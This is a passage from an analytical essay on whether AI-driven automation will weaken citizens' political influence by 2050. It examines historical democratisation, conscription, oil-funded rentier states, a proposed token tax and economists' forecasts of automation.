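Most of this argument depends on AI staying expensive. If small organisations could run very capable models on their own computers, a few companies could not charge what they liked or cut off their critics. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable model in January 2025, Carvalho thought small organisations were more likely to be able to do this, but still expected large companies to dominate the services built on such models.

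Carvalho also argues that robots could make rich families self-sufficient, even if a few companies don't own everything. Past elites, however brutal, needed the people below them. A feudal lord could not grow his own food, and he lived among the stewards, clerks and blacksmiths who ran his estate. With capable enough robots, a rich family could grow its own food, make its own clothes and convert its car factory to build household robots. It would need no workers or customers, and the state would have no wages or sales to tax. This scenario requires much more automation than the rest of the pessimistic case, which could hold even if no household became self-sufficient.

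Amodei explains how citizens who lose their economic leverage could also lose their influence, without anyone using force. Once the economy could run without them, a small group could control policy through its wealth alone. He compares today's fortunes with John D. Rockefeller's, which came to about 2 percent of American GDP, or roughly $600 billion in today's economy. Elon Musk had about $700 billion when Amodei wrote in January 2026, before AI had produced most of its economic effects. Amodei also worries that data centres already account for so much of American economic growth that the government and the technology companies have become reluctant to oppose each other.

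Wealth on this scale makes political influence easier to buy, but Amodei doesn't estimate how much influence it buys. He also runs an AI company, which gives him inside knowledge of the industry and an interest in how people see it. He tells billionaires to support well-designed taxes because otherwise a mob will design worse ones. That reason holds only while the public has enough power to impose taxes. If the pessimists are right, the public will eventually lose that power, and billionaires will be able to ignore his advice.

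### Competition between countries

The arguments so far concern bargaining inside a country. Von Knebel asks why democracies have done so well against dictatorships, and credits their advantages in economic performance, war and handling information. One study he cites found that countries' GDP per person rose by about 20 percent after they became democracies. Democracies have also won an unusually large share of their wars, perhaps because they choose them more carefully and have more motivated soldiers. The Soviet Union's central planners could not process enough information to plan its economy well.

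Automation could erode each of these advantages. If AI systems do most research, a free society's scientists would matter less, and robots don't need to be motivated to work. A dictator with advanced AI could process far more information than Soviet planners could, and collect citizens' data without worrying about privacy. Democracies might then lose wars and markets to dictatorships, or copy their methods to keep up.

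This argument is weaker than it first appears. Von Knebel acknowledges that researchers disagree about whether democracies are more innovative, so there may be no such advantage for automation to remove. Some of democracy's other supposed advantages have little to do with labour. Leaders who must face voters after a failed war have a reason to choose wars carefully, even if machines do the fighting. And a dictator with better computers might still be misinformed if his officials are afraid to report bad news and enter false figures.

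Von Knebel also disagrees with Acemoglu and Robinson about why elites gave people the vote. He doubts that fear of revolt was the main reason, and puts more weight on elites' need for large armies and educated workers. Automation would reduce all three pressures, so the disagreement matters less for forecasting.

### Ill will and neglect

The pessimistic argument has two versions, and people who reject one sometimes think they have answered both. In the first, someone deliberately takes power from citizens. For example, a president uses automated police against the opposition, or wealthy owners fund a campaign to restrict the vote. Automation matters here because it replaces people who might have refused to help. Amodei, for instance, fears that a handful of people could operate a drone army.

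In the other version, officials neglect citizens without meaning them any harm. Today, a finance ministry official who opposes cuts to school spending can argue that worse schools will mean lower wages and less tax revenue in twenty years. In an automated economy that would be false, and kindness would be the only reason left to fund schools. The same would happen with clinics, bus routes and retraining. Each decision would be defensible, and the officials may even like the people they are neglecting. Kulveit and colleagues stress that no deliberate grab for power is necessary, since companies and states will adopt AI for its immediate benefits. Carvalho similarly describes a series of short-sighted steps that is "not a conspiracy".

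Neglect seems to me the wrong word only if it suggests that nobody benefits, because the money saved on schools would go to someone.

 Better-connected groups would ask for it, and officials would have fewer reasons to refuse them.

Democracy ratings should fall if rulers act on ill will by banning parties, packing courts and arresting people, but the ratings might barely change if rulers only neglect citizens. Limits on surveillance and laws requiring human control of weapons would help against a would-be dictator, but they would not stop a neglectful government from letting schools decline.

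Each version also has a weak point. The ill-will version requires elites to act together, but they often compete. Acemoglu (2019), in *Lecture 8. Institutional Change and Democratization*, lists rival theories in which conflict within the elite, rather than fear of the poor, leads to more people getting the vote. Some members of a divided elite might side with citizens to beat the others. The neglect version requires voters to put up with it, but parents can see that a school is getting worse and vote against whoever let it happen. This version therefore works only if elections have influenced governments less than most people assume, and the economic need for citizens has influenced them more.

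### What has to be true

The conclusion that automation will make political elites less responsive by 2050 depends on these premises:

1. Ordinary people owe much of their political influence to the work, taxes and military service that elites have needed from them.
2. Governments that stop needing these things listen to their people less, even if they have plenty of money to spend on them.
3. By 2050, machines do enough of the work, or enough of the policing and fighting, to reduce that need substantially.
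4. A fairly small group owns or controls the machines and receives most of the gains.
5. The machines obey that group. (If nobody controlled them, citizens would still lose influence, but so would elites.)
6. Elections, courts and protest can't make up for the lost leverage.
7. Nothing else about AI, such as better-informed voters, raises citizens' influence by as much as automation lowers it.

Seven premises are enough to call for some caution. Someone who gave each an 85 percent chance, and treated them as independent, would give all seven only a 32 percent chance. That person's combined estimate should probably be higher, because the premises are connected. Rapid automation, for example, would make concentrated ownership more likely. Some premises can also be partly true. If citizens lost half their economic leverage and elections made up for some of it, responsiveness would still fall,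 though perhaps by too little to measure.

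## Did the need for workers and soldiers bring about democracy?

The pessimists' argument rests partly on the historical claim that ordinary people gained political influence because elites needed their work, taxes and military service. If so, countries should have become democratic when elites most needed workers and soldiers. Some did, but many others became democratic for reasons that had little to do with people's labour.

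### The British Reform Act of 1832

In 1830 at most 3 percent of the English population could vote. Manchester had no members of Parliament of its own, while Dunwich, a port that had mostly fallen into the sea, had two. The Great Reform Act of 1832 roughly doubled the electorate. It moved seats to the growing industrial cities and gave the vote to townsmen who occupied property worth £10 a year, and to some tenants in the countryside.

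The prime minister, Earl Grey, told the House of Lords that he wanted to prevent a revolution by "reforming to preserve, and not to overthrow". The French had overthrown their king in July 1830, and since August farm labourers across southern and eastern England had been burning haystacks and smashing threshing machines in the name of an invented leader, Captain Swing. Grey's words fit Acemoglu and Robinson's theory that elites share power when refusing would leave them worse off. But a politician trying to win over reluctant landowners would talk about revolution whatever his motives were.

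Aidt and Franck (2015), in *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution*, looked for better evidence in the general election of 1831, which was in effect a referendum on reform. They counted how many of the 2,818 recorded Swing riots took place within 10 kilometres of each of England's 244 constituencies. They then checked whether voters who had seen more rioting elected more Whigs, the party that supported reform:

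Whig share in 1831 = α₀ + f(Whig share in 1826) + α₁ × Riots + controls + e

The second term adjusts for how strongly a constituency already favoured the Whigs, and the controls include its population, its occupations and the power of local patrons. The coefficient α₁ is the effect of one more riot, in percentage points.

Rioters might have been most active in places that leaned for or against reform for some other reason, so Aidt and Franck tried two more methods. First, they matched constituencies that had more than one riot nearby with similar ones that had one or none. Second, they used the walking time from Sevenoaks in Kent, because the riots spread from there by road. Walking time predicts how many riots a place had, and presumably didn't affect the election in any other way.

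| Method | Estimated effect on the Whig share | Implied average gain from the riots |
|---|---|---|
| Simple regression | 0.47 points per riot | 4.5 points |
| Matching | About 14 points where there was more than one riot | About 11 points |
| Distance from Sevenoaks | 2.53 points per riot | 24 points |

The average constituency had 9.5 riots nearby, and the Whigs' share of seats rose by 13.7 points, from 42.9 to 56.6 percent. Using the simple regression, Aidt and Franck credit the riots with about half of this gain, though the arithmetic gives only a third. The Sevenoaks estimate seems too high, because it implies that the Whigs would have lost ten points without the riots, at a time when petitions for reform far outnumbered petitions against it.

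The riots do not predict the result of the 1830 election, which took place before most of them, so it is less likely that the rioting areas were simply those that already supported the Whigs. But Saiegh (2024), in *Reassessing the Link between Revolutionary Threats and Democratization*, attributes the gap between the estimates to the assumption that every additional riot had the same effect everywhere. He concludes that the evidence supports neither the claim that the riots got the bill passed nor the claim that fear of revolution drove people to vote Whig.

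In *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?*, Aidt and Franck themselves found a smaller role for fear in an earlier vote. In March 1831 the House of Commons approved the bill in principle by 302 votes to 301. Rural rioting had no detectable effect on how MPs voted. Violence in towns had an effect when Aidt and Franck tested it alone, but not when they included petitions and peaceful agitation for reform, which both still mattered. Self-interest mattered too. County MPs were 27 percentage points more likely to support the bill, which offered landowners more seats in the counties and more voters they could influence there.

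A peaceful crowd can also frighten a politician, who may wonder what it will do next. But if MPs changed their votes because petitions and meetings showed them what people wanted, the public had some influence without threatening to withdraw anything.

The Swing rioters did not get the vote in 1832. Their case also fits poorly with the view that power comes from being hard to replace, because threshing machines were taking their winter work. If they did frighten voters, they did so as employers were coming to need them less. They were able to because they overwhelmed the local militias, and the government had to send troops to stop them. Automating policing might matter more for people in their position than automating work.

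### Soldiers and the vote

Many countries extended the vote during or just after a major war. To explain this, Ticchi and Vindigni (2008) theorize in *War and endogenous democracy* that conscripts fight hard only if they have something to gain from it. The elite can promise them a larger share of the country's income, and in this theory, as in Acemoglu and Robinson's, giving them the vote makes that promise easier to believe.

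The timing roughly fits the idea that the need for soldiers helped bring about democracy. Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage studied 13 great powers between 1600 and 2000 and found that armies became much larger in the nineteenth century, when railways made it possible to move and supply them. In the late twentieth century, weapons that could strike precisely from a distance made mass armies less desirable. The vote spread widely between these changes, but so did factories, schools and newspapers, any of which could have helped to extend it.

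In *Martial Origins of Democracy*, Ingesson, Lindberg and colleagues tested the connection between conscription and democracy. Countries with conscription were more likely to extend the vote to more men, but only in wartime. Conscription wasn't associated with other kinds of democratic reform, and it didn't protect democracies from coups. This supports a narrow version of the theory, in which soldiers gain influence while a government is relying on them to fight.

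Such bargains seem to have been rare. *Democracy by mistake* (Treisman 2020) found good evidence of them in about 5 percent of the transitions to democracy it examined. One was in Italy in 1912, when Prime Minister Giovanni Giolitti extended the vote while conscripts were fighting in Libya. Foreign policy failures, including lost wars, contributed to 17 percent of the transitions. Argentina's generals, for example, lost power because their defeat in the Falklands in 1982 discredited them, not because they wanted to reward their conscripts.

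### Whose protests led to democracy?

If leverage comes from work, protests by people whose work matters most to the economy should succeed more often than others. In *Who Revolts?*, Dahlum, Knutsen and Wig (2019) recorded which social groups dominated the major movements against governments in about 150 countries from 1900 to 2006. Democracy was more likely to follow a movement of industrial workers than any other kind of movement, or no mass movement at all. The result for workers held when they allowed for other explanations, but the evidence for middle-class movements was mixed. Peasant movements rarely led to democratic reform.

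This is good evidence for the pessimists' premise. In much of the world peasants outnumbered factory workers for most of the century, so numbers alone can't explain the difference. It is less clear that workers' power to stop production explains it. In *We checked 100 years of protests in 150 countries*, their summary for general readers, Dahlum and her colleagues emphasise that workers could coordinate through unions, social democratic parties and international labour networks. Those organisations grew out of factory work, but some of what they did, such as running candidates, doesn't depend on employers needing workers. Workers may also have found it easier to organise under governments that were already weakening.

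Educated people have also mattered. *Intellectuals and Democratization, 1905–1912 and 1989–1996* (Kurzman and Leahey, 2004) found that countries where more adults had higher education moved further towards democracy between 1989 and 1996. Its historical evidence suggests that intellectuals were also important in the wave of democratisation before the First World War. Their influence probably came from their ideas and ability to organise, since a government can function for quite a while without their work. But graduates also staff ministries, hospitals and engineering firms, so the 1989–1996 result could partly reflect a need for skilled labour.

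### Property owners, parties and mistakes

The political scientists Ben Ansell and David Samuels argue that newly rich groups wanted political rights to protect themselves from a state that older elites controlled. They doubt that democracy came mainly from the poor threatening to take the money of the rich. On this view, unequal land ownership makes democracy less likely because the old elite is strong, but unequal incomes can make democracy more likely because they are a sign that new groups are getting rich.

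Parts of the 1832 story fit this well. The Act gave votes to people with property, and Aidt and Franck found that industrialists made up twice as large a share of the bill's supporters in the Commons as of its opponents. If Ansell and Samuels are right, economic power did help create democracy, but it was mostly the power of property owners. Something else must then explain how people without property got the vote. In Britain, party competition was part of the explanation. The Liberals gave the vote to rural householders in 1884, and Treisman cites evidence that some Liberals expected to win the next elections as a result. He also notes that rural demonstrations had alarmed the more nervous members of Parliament, so fear may have played a part.

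More broadly, Treisman argues that most rulers never meant to give up power. He read historical accounts of 270 episodes of democratisation between 1800 and 2015 and judged whether each fitted five theories in which rulers deliberately choose democracy. He also looked for mistakes, meaning choices that served the ruler less well than another option available at the time.

| What contributed to democratisation | Share of cases |
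|---|---|
| Rulers committed themselves to redistribution to prevent a revolution | 5% |
| Rulers wanted citizens to fight in a war | 5% |
| A ruling party hoped to gain voters | 5% |
| Reformers wanted to reduce patronage | 2% |
| Deadlocked groups reached a compromise | 16% |
| Rulers made at least one important mistake | 74% |

These shares are averages across eight definitions of democratisation, and some cases appear in more than one row. The mistakes varied. General Augusto Pinochet of Chile called a referendum in 1988 that he was sure he would win, and lost it. King Louis-Philippe of France refused even mild reforms in 1848 and lost his throne.

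The table doesn't show that economic leverage explains 5 or 10 percent of cases and blunders most of the rest. Louis-Philippe's refusal was a mistake only because the people of Paris were able to overthrow him. Historians mention popular mobilisation in 75 to 84 percent of Treisman's cases, and he accepts that mistakes usually set off causes that were already present. His definition of a mistake is also broad, since almost any ruler who lost power could have done something better. And he studied only cases in which democracy arrived, so his count can't show how often rulers made similar mistakes and kept power. A ruler with automated police might be as stubborn as Louis-Philippe and stay in power.

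### Foreign pressure and the spread of ideas

Some countries became democratic because foreigners insisted on it. Treisman classes 23 percent of his cases as deliberate democratization. In about two thirds of these, the rulers acted for reasons outside the five theories, including foreign occupation and international pressure. Japan became a democracy under American occupation after the Second World War. In 1871 Otto von Bismarck wanted to negotiate peace with an elected French assembly because he thought an agreement with unelected leaders wouldn't last.

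Revolutions abroad also had an effect. Treisman cites Toke Aidt and Peter Jensen's finding that European countries extended the vote more often after revolutionary events anywhere in Europe. Aidt, Leon and colleagues argue in *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* that elites made democratic reforms to head off credible threats of revolution. That is plausible, but a revolution abroad can also give reformers new ideas and confidence, and we can't tell from the timing of reforms how much each mattered. The economist Roger Congleton also objects that many large demonstrations led to no obvious reform.

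The influence of ideas is hard to measure. In their study of the vote of March 1831, Aidt and Franck recorded which MPs had taken a Grand Tour of the Continent as young men and might have picked up foreign political ideas. These MPs were no more likely to support reform than others in the same party. Ideas may have had little effect, or they may have already influenced who became a Whig.

### India after 1947

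India is a difficult case for any theory based on workers' leverage. Its 1950 constitution gave every adult the vote when most people worked on the land and fewer than one in five could read. Industrial workers were a small minority, and the huge army India raised in the Second World War consisted of volunteers. Few people would have predicted a lasting democracy from the record of peasant movements elsewhere.

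The leverage theory explains why the British left India better than it explains why Indian leaders then gave landless labourers the vote. Indians boycotted British goods, went on strike and refused to pay the salt tax, which helped make the country too costly for Britain to govern. But the Congress party dominated politics at independence, and landless labourers had little means of forcing it to let them vote. In many other former colonies, leaders of mass movements soon set up one-party states. The convictions of India's leaders, their experience of limited elections under British rule and the difficulty of holding together such a varied country explain its democracy more convincingly.

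India is only one case in a count of countries, but it had about a seventh of the world's people in 1950. A theory that can't explain India therefore can't explain how a large share of the world's people gained political rights.

### How much does leverage explain?

Rulers who gave way to prevent a revolution, or to get citizens to fight, account for at most about 10 percent of Treisman's cases. This is probably a low estimate of how often the need for workers and soldiers brought about democracy, because it leaves out every government that workers helped to overthrow. Counting all the cases with mass unrest would raise the figure to about 80 percent, which is surely too high, because some of those crowds were angry about a rigged election or a lost war, and many of the people in them had no special economic importance.

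Economic leverage was plausibly an important cause of between a quarter and a half of transitions to democracy. The share was probably higher in industrial countries and lower in former colonies and countries under occupation. This range is a judgement, since nobody has coded the cases for economic leverage. Counting the power to riot as economic leverage would raise the figure, but the Swing rioters are a reason to treat the two separately.

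### What keeps democracies going

Even if leverage had created every democracy, losing it might not end them, because what creates a democracy may differ from what keeps it going. *Modernization* (Przeworski and Limongi, 1997) made this distinction central to the study of democracy. Rich countries are more often democratic than poor ones. This could be because dictatorships turn into democracies as they get richer, or because democracies arise for many reasons and then survive better in rich countries.

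Przeworski and Limongi compared the two explanations using 135 countries between 1950 and 1990. Economic development didn't make dictatorships more likely to become democracies, but it did make democracies more likely to last. No democracy fell in a country richer than Argentina was in 1975, when its income per person was $6,055 in 1985 prices. India was an exception among poorer countries because its democracy survived, apart from 21 months of emergency rule in the 1970s, even though it was far poorer than Argentina.

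Later researchers have challenged both halves of this finding. Boix and Stokes argued in 2003 that development also helps to create democracies, and that before the Second World War this effect was stronger than its effect on survival. Acemoglu, Robinson and two colleagues found in *Reevaluating the Modernization Hypothesis* that high incomes neither bring democracy about nor prevent its collapse. In their view, differences in countries' histories, such as how they organised agriculture, made some countries both richer and more democratic. Boix replied in *Democracy, Development and the International System* that development both creates and stabilises democracies, though its effect depends partly on international conditions.

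This dispute is unsettled, so it would be unwise to treat $6,055 as a threshold above which democracies are safe. Przeworski and Limongi were also studying whether democracies collapsed. They would not have counted a decline like the one V-Dem recorded in the United States in 2025, where elections continued while checks on the president weakened.

The end of mass conscription is a more direct test of whether people lose their rights when elites stop needing them. Konstantinidis describes how Britain and the United States returned to professional armies after the world wars, once the danger had passed, and how France, Italy and Spain moved in the same direction after the Cold War. None of these countries took the vote away from the men they stopped conscripting, which is evidence against the idea that rights last only as long as the service that helped to win them. But those governments still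 needed the same men as workers and taxpayers, so the test covers only the loss of their leverage as soldiers.

Political rights can also help people defend themselves. Aidt and Leon-Ablan, in *Can Democratic Reforms Promote Political Activism?*, found that petitioning increased in the areas that gained representation in 1832, partly because local groups became better at mobilising people. Areas that lost representation became less active. Losing representation can therefore make people less able to defend themselves, but only after someone has begun to take it away.

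Haggard and Kaufman's *Inequality and Regime Change* found that conflict between elites and the masses over distribution drove fewer than a third of the reversions to dictatorship it studied. Automation could make such conflicts more common, but a forecast that simply reverses the history of democratisation would describe a path that most failed democracies didn't take.

None of this shows that democracy could survive if citizens lost their economic leverage. The rich democracies that survived were mostly countries that needed large numbers of skilled workers, so their record can't show whether wealth or the need for workers protected them. If wealth did, automation could make democracies safer by making them richer. But if the need for workers did, a country could lose that protection even as automation made it very rich. Countries that got rich without needing much work from their citizens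 are a better test.

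## What do oil states show about governments that do not depend on taxpayers?

Kuwaitis pay no income tax, and most who work have government jobs funded by oil. Kuwait is a rentier state, one that gets most of its revenue from a source such as oil and little from taxing its people. Pessimists about AI often point to such states because a government funded by AI profits would not need its citizens' taxes either. The comparison gives some support to the fear that this kind of money keeps dictators in power, but much less to the fear that democracies will stop listening to their voters, partly because no rich democracy has ever replaced taxes on its people with oil revenue.

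### What oil money does for a government

*Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) collects the main arguments from specialists on the Middle East that oil hinders democracy. A government with enough oil can avoid taxing its people. Historians of early modern England and France argue that people demanded representation because their kings wanted to tax them. People who pay no taxes may therefore demand less representation. The government can also spend heavily on jobs and subsidies for those who might otherwise oppose it, and it can prevent independent groups from forming. If that fails, it can afford more police and soldiers.

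As protests spread through the Arab world in early 2011, King Abdullah of Saudi Arabia announced about $130 billion of spending on housing, wages and jobs. The plans included 60,000 new jobs in the Interior Ministry, which runs the police.

Oil also changes what a government gains from looking after its people. Suppose a school programme costs $100 million and raises the pupils' lifetime earnings by $400 million in today's money. A government that taxes earnings at 35 percent gets $140 million back, which more than covers the cost. At a tax rate of 5 percent, it gets back only $20 million and needs some other reason to fund the programme.

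Not every specialist accepts the link between taxes and representation. Ross quotes John Waterbury, who found that harsh taxes in the Middle East had caused revolts but not demands for democracy.

### The statistical dispute

Ross tested the theory on 113 countries between 1971 and 1997, with this equation:

Democracy = a + b₁ × Oil + b₂ × Minerals + b₃ × log(Income) + b₄ × Islam + b₅ × OECD + b₆ × Earlier democracy + year effects + e

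Ross's regression predicts Democracy, a score from 0 to 10, from Oil, the value of fuel exports as a share of GDP. It also includes Islam, the Muslim share of the population, and OECD, which marks membership in a group of mostly rich countries. Ross measured all the explanatory variables five years before the democracy score, to make it less likely that the result reflected an effect of democracy on oil exports. A rise of one standard deviation in oil exports lowered the democracy score by 0.49 points. A country as reliant on oil as Kuwait or Nigeria would lose about 1.5 points.

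He then tested the possible mechanisms by adding them to the equation one at a time. If oil harms democracy by making taxes unnecessary, its coefficient should shrink once the equation includes taxes. It shrank by 17 percent, compared with 7 percent when he added government consumption and 6 percent when he added military spending. The tests are crude, but they suggest that the lack of taxation is only a small part of the explanation.

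Ross mostly compared different countries, and Saudi Arabia differs from Denmark in many ways besides oil. A common remedy is to give each country its own constant (a "fixed effect"), so that the estimate depends on changes within countries. Ross reported in a footnote that when he did this, the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant.

Haber and Menaldo (2011) addressed this problem in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* by using data going back to 1800 to test whether countries became less democratic as they came to depend more on oil or minerals. Of 53 resource-reliant countries, 8 showed that pattern, 19 showed the opposite, and 26 showed no clear pattern. In a larger fixed-effects analysis of 163 countries, more oil was associated with slightly more democracy.

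Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The big oil change*, reanalysed the same data and reached a different conclusion. They objected that comparing an oil state with its own past can't show what would have happened without oil. Oil states became more democratic after the 1970s, but other countries democratised much more.

They also argued that the effect of oil had changed. Until the 1970s a few foreign companies took most of the profits from oil in poorer countries. Governments then seized the companies' assets or forced them to accept new contracts. By one estimate that Andersen and Ross cite, governments received half of the profits in the early 1960s, and the seizures had lifted that to 98 percent by 1974. The yearly chance of a transition to democracy diverged soon afterwards:

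| Period | Little or no oil | At least $100 of oil per person | At least $500 of oil per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1940–1980 | 1.67% | 1.74% | 1.90% |
| 1981–2002 | 3.70% | 1.56% | 0.74% |

At the later rates, the chance of a transition within 20 years is about 53 percent without oil and 27 percent with at least $100 of oil per person.

Andersen and Ross found the same change using Haber and Menaldo's statistical model, including its fixed effects, when they let the effect of oil differ before and after a chosen year. The later effect was clearly negative for every year they tried from 1982 to 1990, but its size is much less certain. In one version, an extra $2,618 of oil income per person lowers a country's democracy score by 1 point out of 100 over five years if the change came in 1980, and by 4.7 points if it came in 1984.

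They admit they can't prove nationalisation was the cause. The timing also fits the end of the Cold War, when communist governments fell across Eastern Europe, mostly in countries with little oil.

Later studies have not settled the matter. Ross (2015) reviewed the field and found robust evidence that petroleum makes authoritarian governments last longer. *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, by O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent, found no robust long-run effect of oil on three measures of democracy. According to a University of Virginia summary of their article, David Waldner and Benjamin Smith see a bias in which countries are available to study. Without oil, larger neighbours might have absorbed some small Gulf monarchies. Because these monarchies survived, they appear in the data, where their oil can look like the reason they are monarchies.

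On balance, oil has probably helped dictatorships survive since about 1980. But pessimists about AI need evidence for the stronger claim that a government with a new source of money stops responding to people who already have political rights.

### Norway and Kuwait

Norway struck oil in the North Sea in 1969. By then its governments had answered to parliament since 1884, and both women and men had been able to vote since 1913. Norwegians still pay some of the highest taxes in the world. The state saves its oil income in a fund and aims to spend only the expected return, about 3 percent of the fund a year.

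Kuwait's rulers once relied on local merchants for money, which gave the merchants a say in government. Jill Crystal, whose research Ross cites, found that oil made the rulers of Kuwait and Qatar less accountable to the merchants, whose money they no longer needed. Pessimists about automation predict that citizens in general will lose influence in a similar way.

Ordinary Kuwaitis, however, gained an elected parliament in 1963, after oil had made the state rich. The parliament questioned ministers and blocked laws, although its voters paid no income tax. Emirs suspended it twice in the twentieth century, and in 2024 the emir dissolved it again and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years. He could do so without risking the state's oil revenue.

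Democracy may survive oil wealth if it is established first. Bergougui and Murshed (2020) provide some support for this. In their data on 100 developing countries, oil appears to harm democracy if one ignores earlier institutions that favoured democracy. Norway was a democracy before it found oil, but it is a poor test of what happens when a government stops needing taxpayers, because its government still needs them and still gains when they earn more. In 1995 fuel exports were worth 13 percent of Norway's GDP, compared with 46 percent in Kuwait.

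Other democracies give mixed evidence. Venezuela relied on oil more than Norway did and had competitive elections for four decades, but Hugo Chávez then used an oil boom to help entrench his power. Guyana began pumping oil in 2019, and *Ballots over Barrels* (Swenson and Schmoll) finds that oil has not fundamentally transformed its politics, though it has had only a few years to do so. Andersen and Ross note that other studies find no average effect of oil on democracies.

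Those studies usually measure whether a country stays democratic, which could hide a loss of responsiveness. Ellis Goldberg, Erik Wibbels and Eric Mvukiyehe instead studied politics within a democracy, using 73 years of data on American states. States that depended more on natural resources had less competitive politics. This is probably the most relevant result for rich democracies, since politicians who face little competition have less reason to follow the median voter. However, it is only one study, and people in resource-rich states such as Texas and Louisiana did not lose the vote.

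### Do people demand more when they pay tax?

Field experiments can test one part of the theory directly. In 2016 the provincial government in Kananga, a large city in the Democratic Republic of Congo, began a campaign to collect property tax. Jonathan Weigel randomised which of 356 neighbourhoods the collectors visited. In the neighbourhoods they visited, 11.6 percent of owners paid, compared with 0.1 percent in the others.

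Residents of the taxed neighbourhoods were also about 5 percentage points more likely to attend a town hall meeting or submit an evaluation of the government, a 31 percent increase. Taking part cost the average person about a day's household income in time and travel, so the increase was a change in behaviour, not just in survey answers.

Most people in the taxed neighbourhoods never paid, so paying may not be what led them to take part. They also came to believe that the government had more money and a greater duty to provide services. Perhaps they took part because they had learned that the government could do something for them. If so, people might make demands of a visibly rich government even if it taxed nobody.

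Laura Paler's experiment in Indonesia tested whether the source of a government's money affects how citizens hold it to account, separately from the act of collecting that money. Her public information campaign, with 1,863 people in Blora, a district in Java, led some participants to think of the district's budget as their own taxes and others to think of it as a windfall from natural resources. Those who thought about taxes were more willing to monitor the budget and to act against the incumbent. But learning how the government spent its money made people in the windfall group care more about misuse, so secrecy may be part of the problem in oil states.

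In a similar comparison in Ghana and Uganda, published in 2019, Brandon de la Cuesta, Helen Milner and colleagues found that people demanded as much accountability for oil and aid money as for taxes.

Together, the experiments suggest that taxation makes people somewhat more demanding in some places, but they do not test whether governments meet those demands. The participants had also paid little tax before, whereas citizens of countries that have had parties, unions and newspapers for a century might keep making demands after they stopped paying taxes.

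### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

The most important difference between oil and AI is probably who gets the money. Oil had no visible effect on democratic transitions when private companies kept most of the profits, and private companies own most of today's leading AI systems. If they keep the profits, governments will have less to spend on buying loyalty and repressing dissent than Kuwait does. This would not restore citizens' leverage, because a government short of money might listen to the AI companies instead of voters, as Carvalho fears. The oil comparison fits best where the state owns the AI or taxes it heavily.

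Governments may find it difficult to tax AI heavily. An oil field can't leave the country, which is one reason governments were able to seize so many in the 1970s. AI companies can move the ownership of their software to low-tax countries and run their models in data centres there. A small country whose people use foreign AI might lose its income tax revenue and gain no revenue from AI.

The Gulf states still need workers, but they rely mostly on foreigners. More than two thirds of Kuwait's residents are foreigners. They build the roads and staff the hospitals but can't vote, and the government can deport those who strike. Kuwaiti citizens, whose work matters much less to the economy, receive free health care and secure jobs. This fits poorly with the theory that influence comes from being needed. It suggests that legal status can matter more than economic importance, and that rulers may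 treat people well without needing their labour.

In some respects, however, the danger from automation may be greater than oil states suggest. Kuwaiti citizens are a small group sharing a large income, and their rulers still need some of them as officials and soldiers. An automated state would need neither citizens nor migrants. Oil states also run short of money when prices fall. Jordan, which depended on foreign aid and money sent home by workers abroad, faced more pressure for political representation when both declined in the 1980s. If AI revenue only grew, a government might never have to ask its people for help.

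Elections are the main reason to expect a milder outcome. Most of the countries likely to earn a lot from AI already hold them, though China is a large exception. The evidence that oil protects dictators therefore bears directly on whether China will become more responsive, but only indirectly on the United States or Germany. If governments in established democracies stopped needing taxpayers, it would be reasonable to expect them to become somewhat less responsive, but the oil record gives little reason to expect a collapse.

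### People who pay little tax

Rentier theory concerns where a government's total revenue comes from, so it can be right even though politicians heed many people who pay little or no income tax, such as students and low-paid workers. As with pensioners, other people's taxes cover the cost, and the government still gains if today's students earn good wages later.

Alaska is a better example, because oil supplied most of the state's revenue for decades. It abolished its personal income tax in 1980 and has paid every eligible resident a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker cut the dividend by about half. Mike Dunleavy won the next election after promising to restore it in full, but the legislature refused to pay that much. Neither contentment nor low taxes kept Alaskans from making demands. However, their governor has no army to use against them, and federal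 courts protect their right to vote.

### A tax on AI use

Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, accept the comparison with rentier states and conclude that governments should pass new taxes on AI while they still have a reason to look after their people. They propose a token tax. Tokens are the pieces of text, often words or parts of words, that a language model reads and writes. AI companies commonly charge by the token, and with a 10 percent tax, a company that billed a customer $1 would owe the government 10 cents.

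The customer's country would collect the tax, wherever the data centre was. Companies would find it harder to avoid the tax by moving, and countries without AI companies of their own would get a share. To discourage under-reporting, the cloud provider that runs the model would check the number of tokens. If it couldn't, companies would pay a standard amount for that type of model, an idea borrowed from Norway's oil taxes. As a last resort, auditors would inspect the company's systems. Irwin and his co-authors concede that only these inspections would work at present. Companies that run models on their own computers could avoid the tax, and the United States might retaliate with tariffs, as it has threatened to do over European taxes on digital services.

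A more basic weakness of the proposal is that it would exempt AI that businesses buy for their own operations, to avoid discouraging investment. A company that replaced its accountants with AI would therefore pay no tax on the tokens it used, and the revenue might be small compared with the income tax the accountants used to pay.

A token tax would not give citizens back their leverage either. They could withhold the money only by giving up AI services, and few would notice paying it, so it might not prompt the kind of participation Weigel saw in Kananga. If the tax raised a lot of money, the government would depend on AI companies' sales much as Kuwait depends on oil. Irwin and colleagues also suggest phasing the tax in only once AI profits become very large, but that delay would give a later parliament time to repeal it. Paying the revenue out as a dividend, as Alaska does, would at least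 give voters a sum they could see and defend.

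## How much work could be automated by 2050, and who would own the gains?

A government can fund itself mostly from AI profits only if machines do a very large share of the work. The pessimistic argument therefore depends on automation becoming extensive enough to remove citizens' economic leverage. This would also have to happen well before 2050, because politics takes time to change and researchers take time to detect the change. For instance, the sample rule based on opinion surveys compares 2015–2024 with 2037–2046, so it would probably show very little change if machines took over most jobs only in 2045.

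### What economists expect

The most detailed forecasts come from *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed four groups from October 2025 to February 2026: 69 economists, 52 people who work at AI companies or on AI policy, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. The survey took about eight hours on average. Only about 3 percent of the invited experts finished it, and the economists who did were younger and less cited than the rest, so the sample may be unrepresentative.

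Respondents considered three levels that AI might reach by the end of 2030. An ability counted only if AI could do the task as cheaply and reliably as a person, whether or not anyone was using it.

| Scenario | What AI can do by 2030 | Economists' average probability |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | Half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day; unload dishwashers in some homes | 39% |
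| Moderate | Almost all freelance software jobs that take five days; drive a taxi anywhere a person can | 47% |
| Rapid | Beat people at most mental and physical tasks; help out in any home or factory | 14% |

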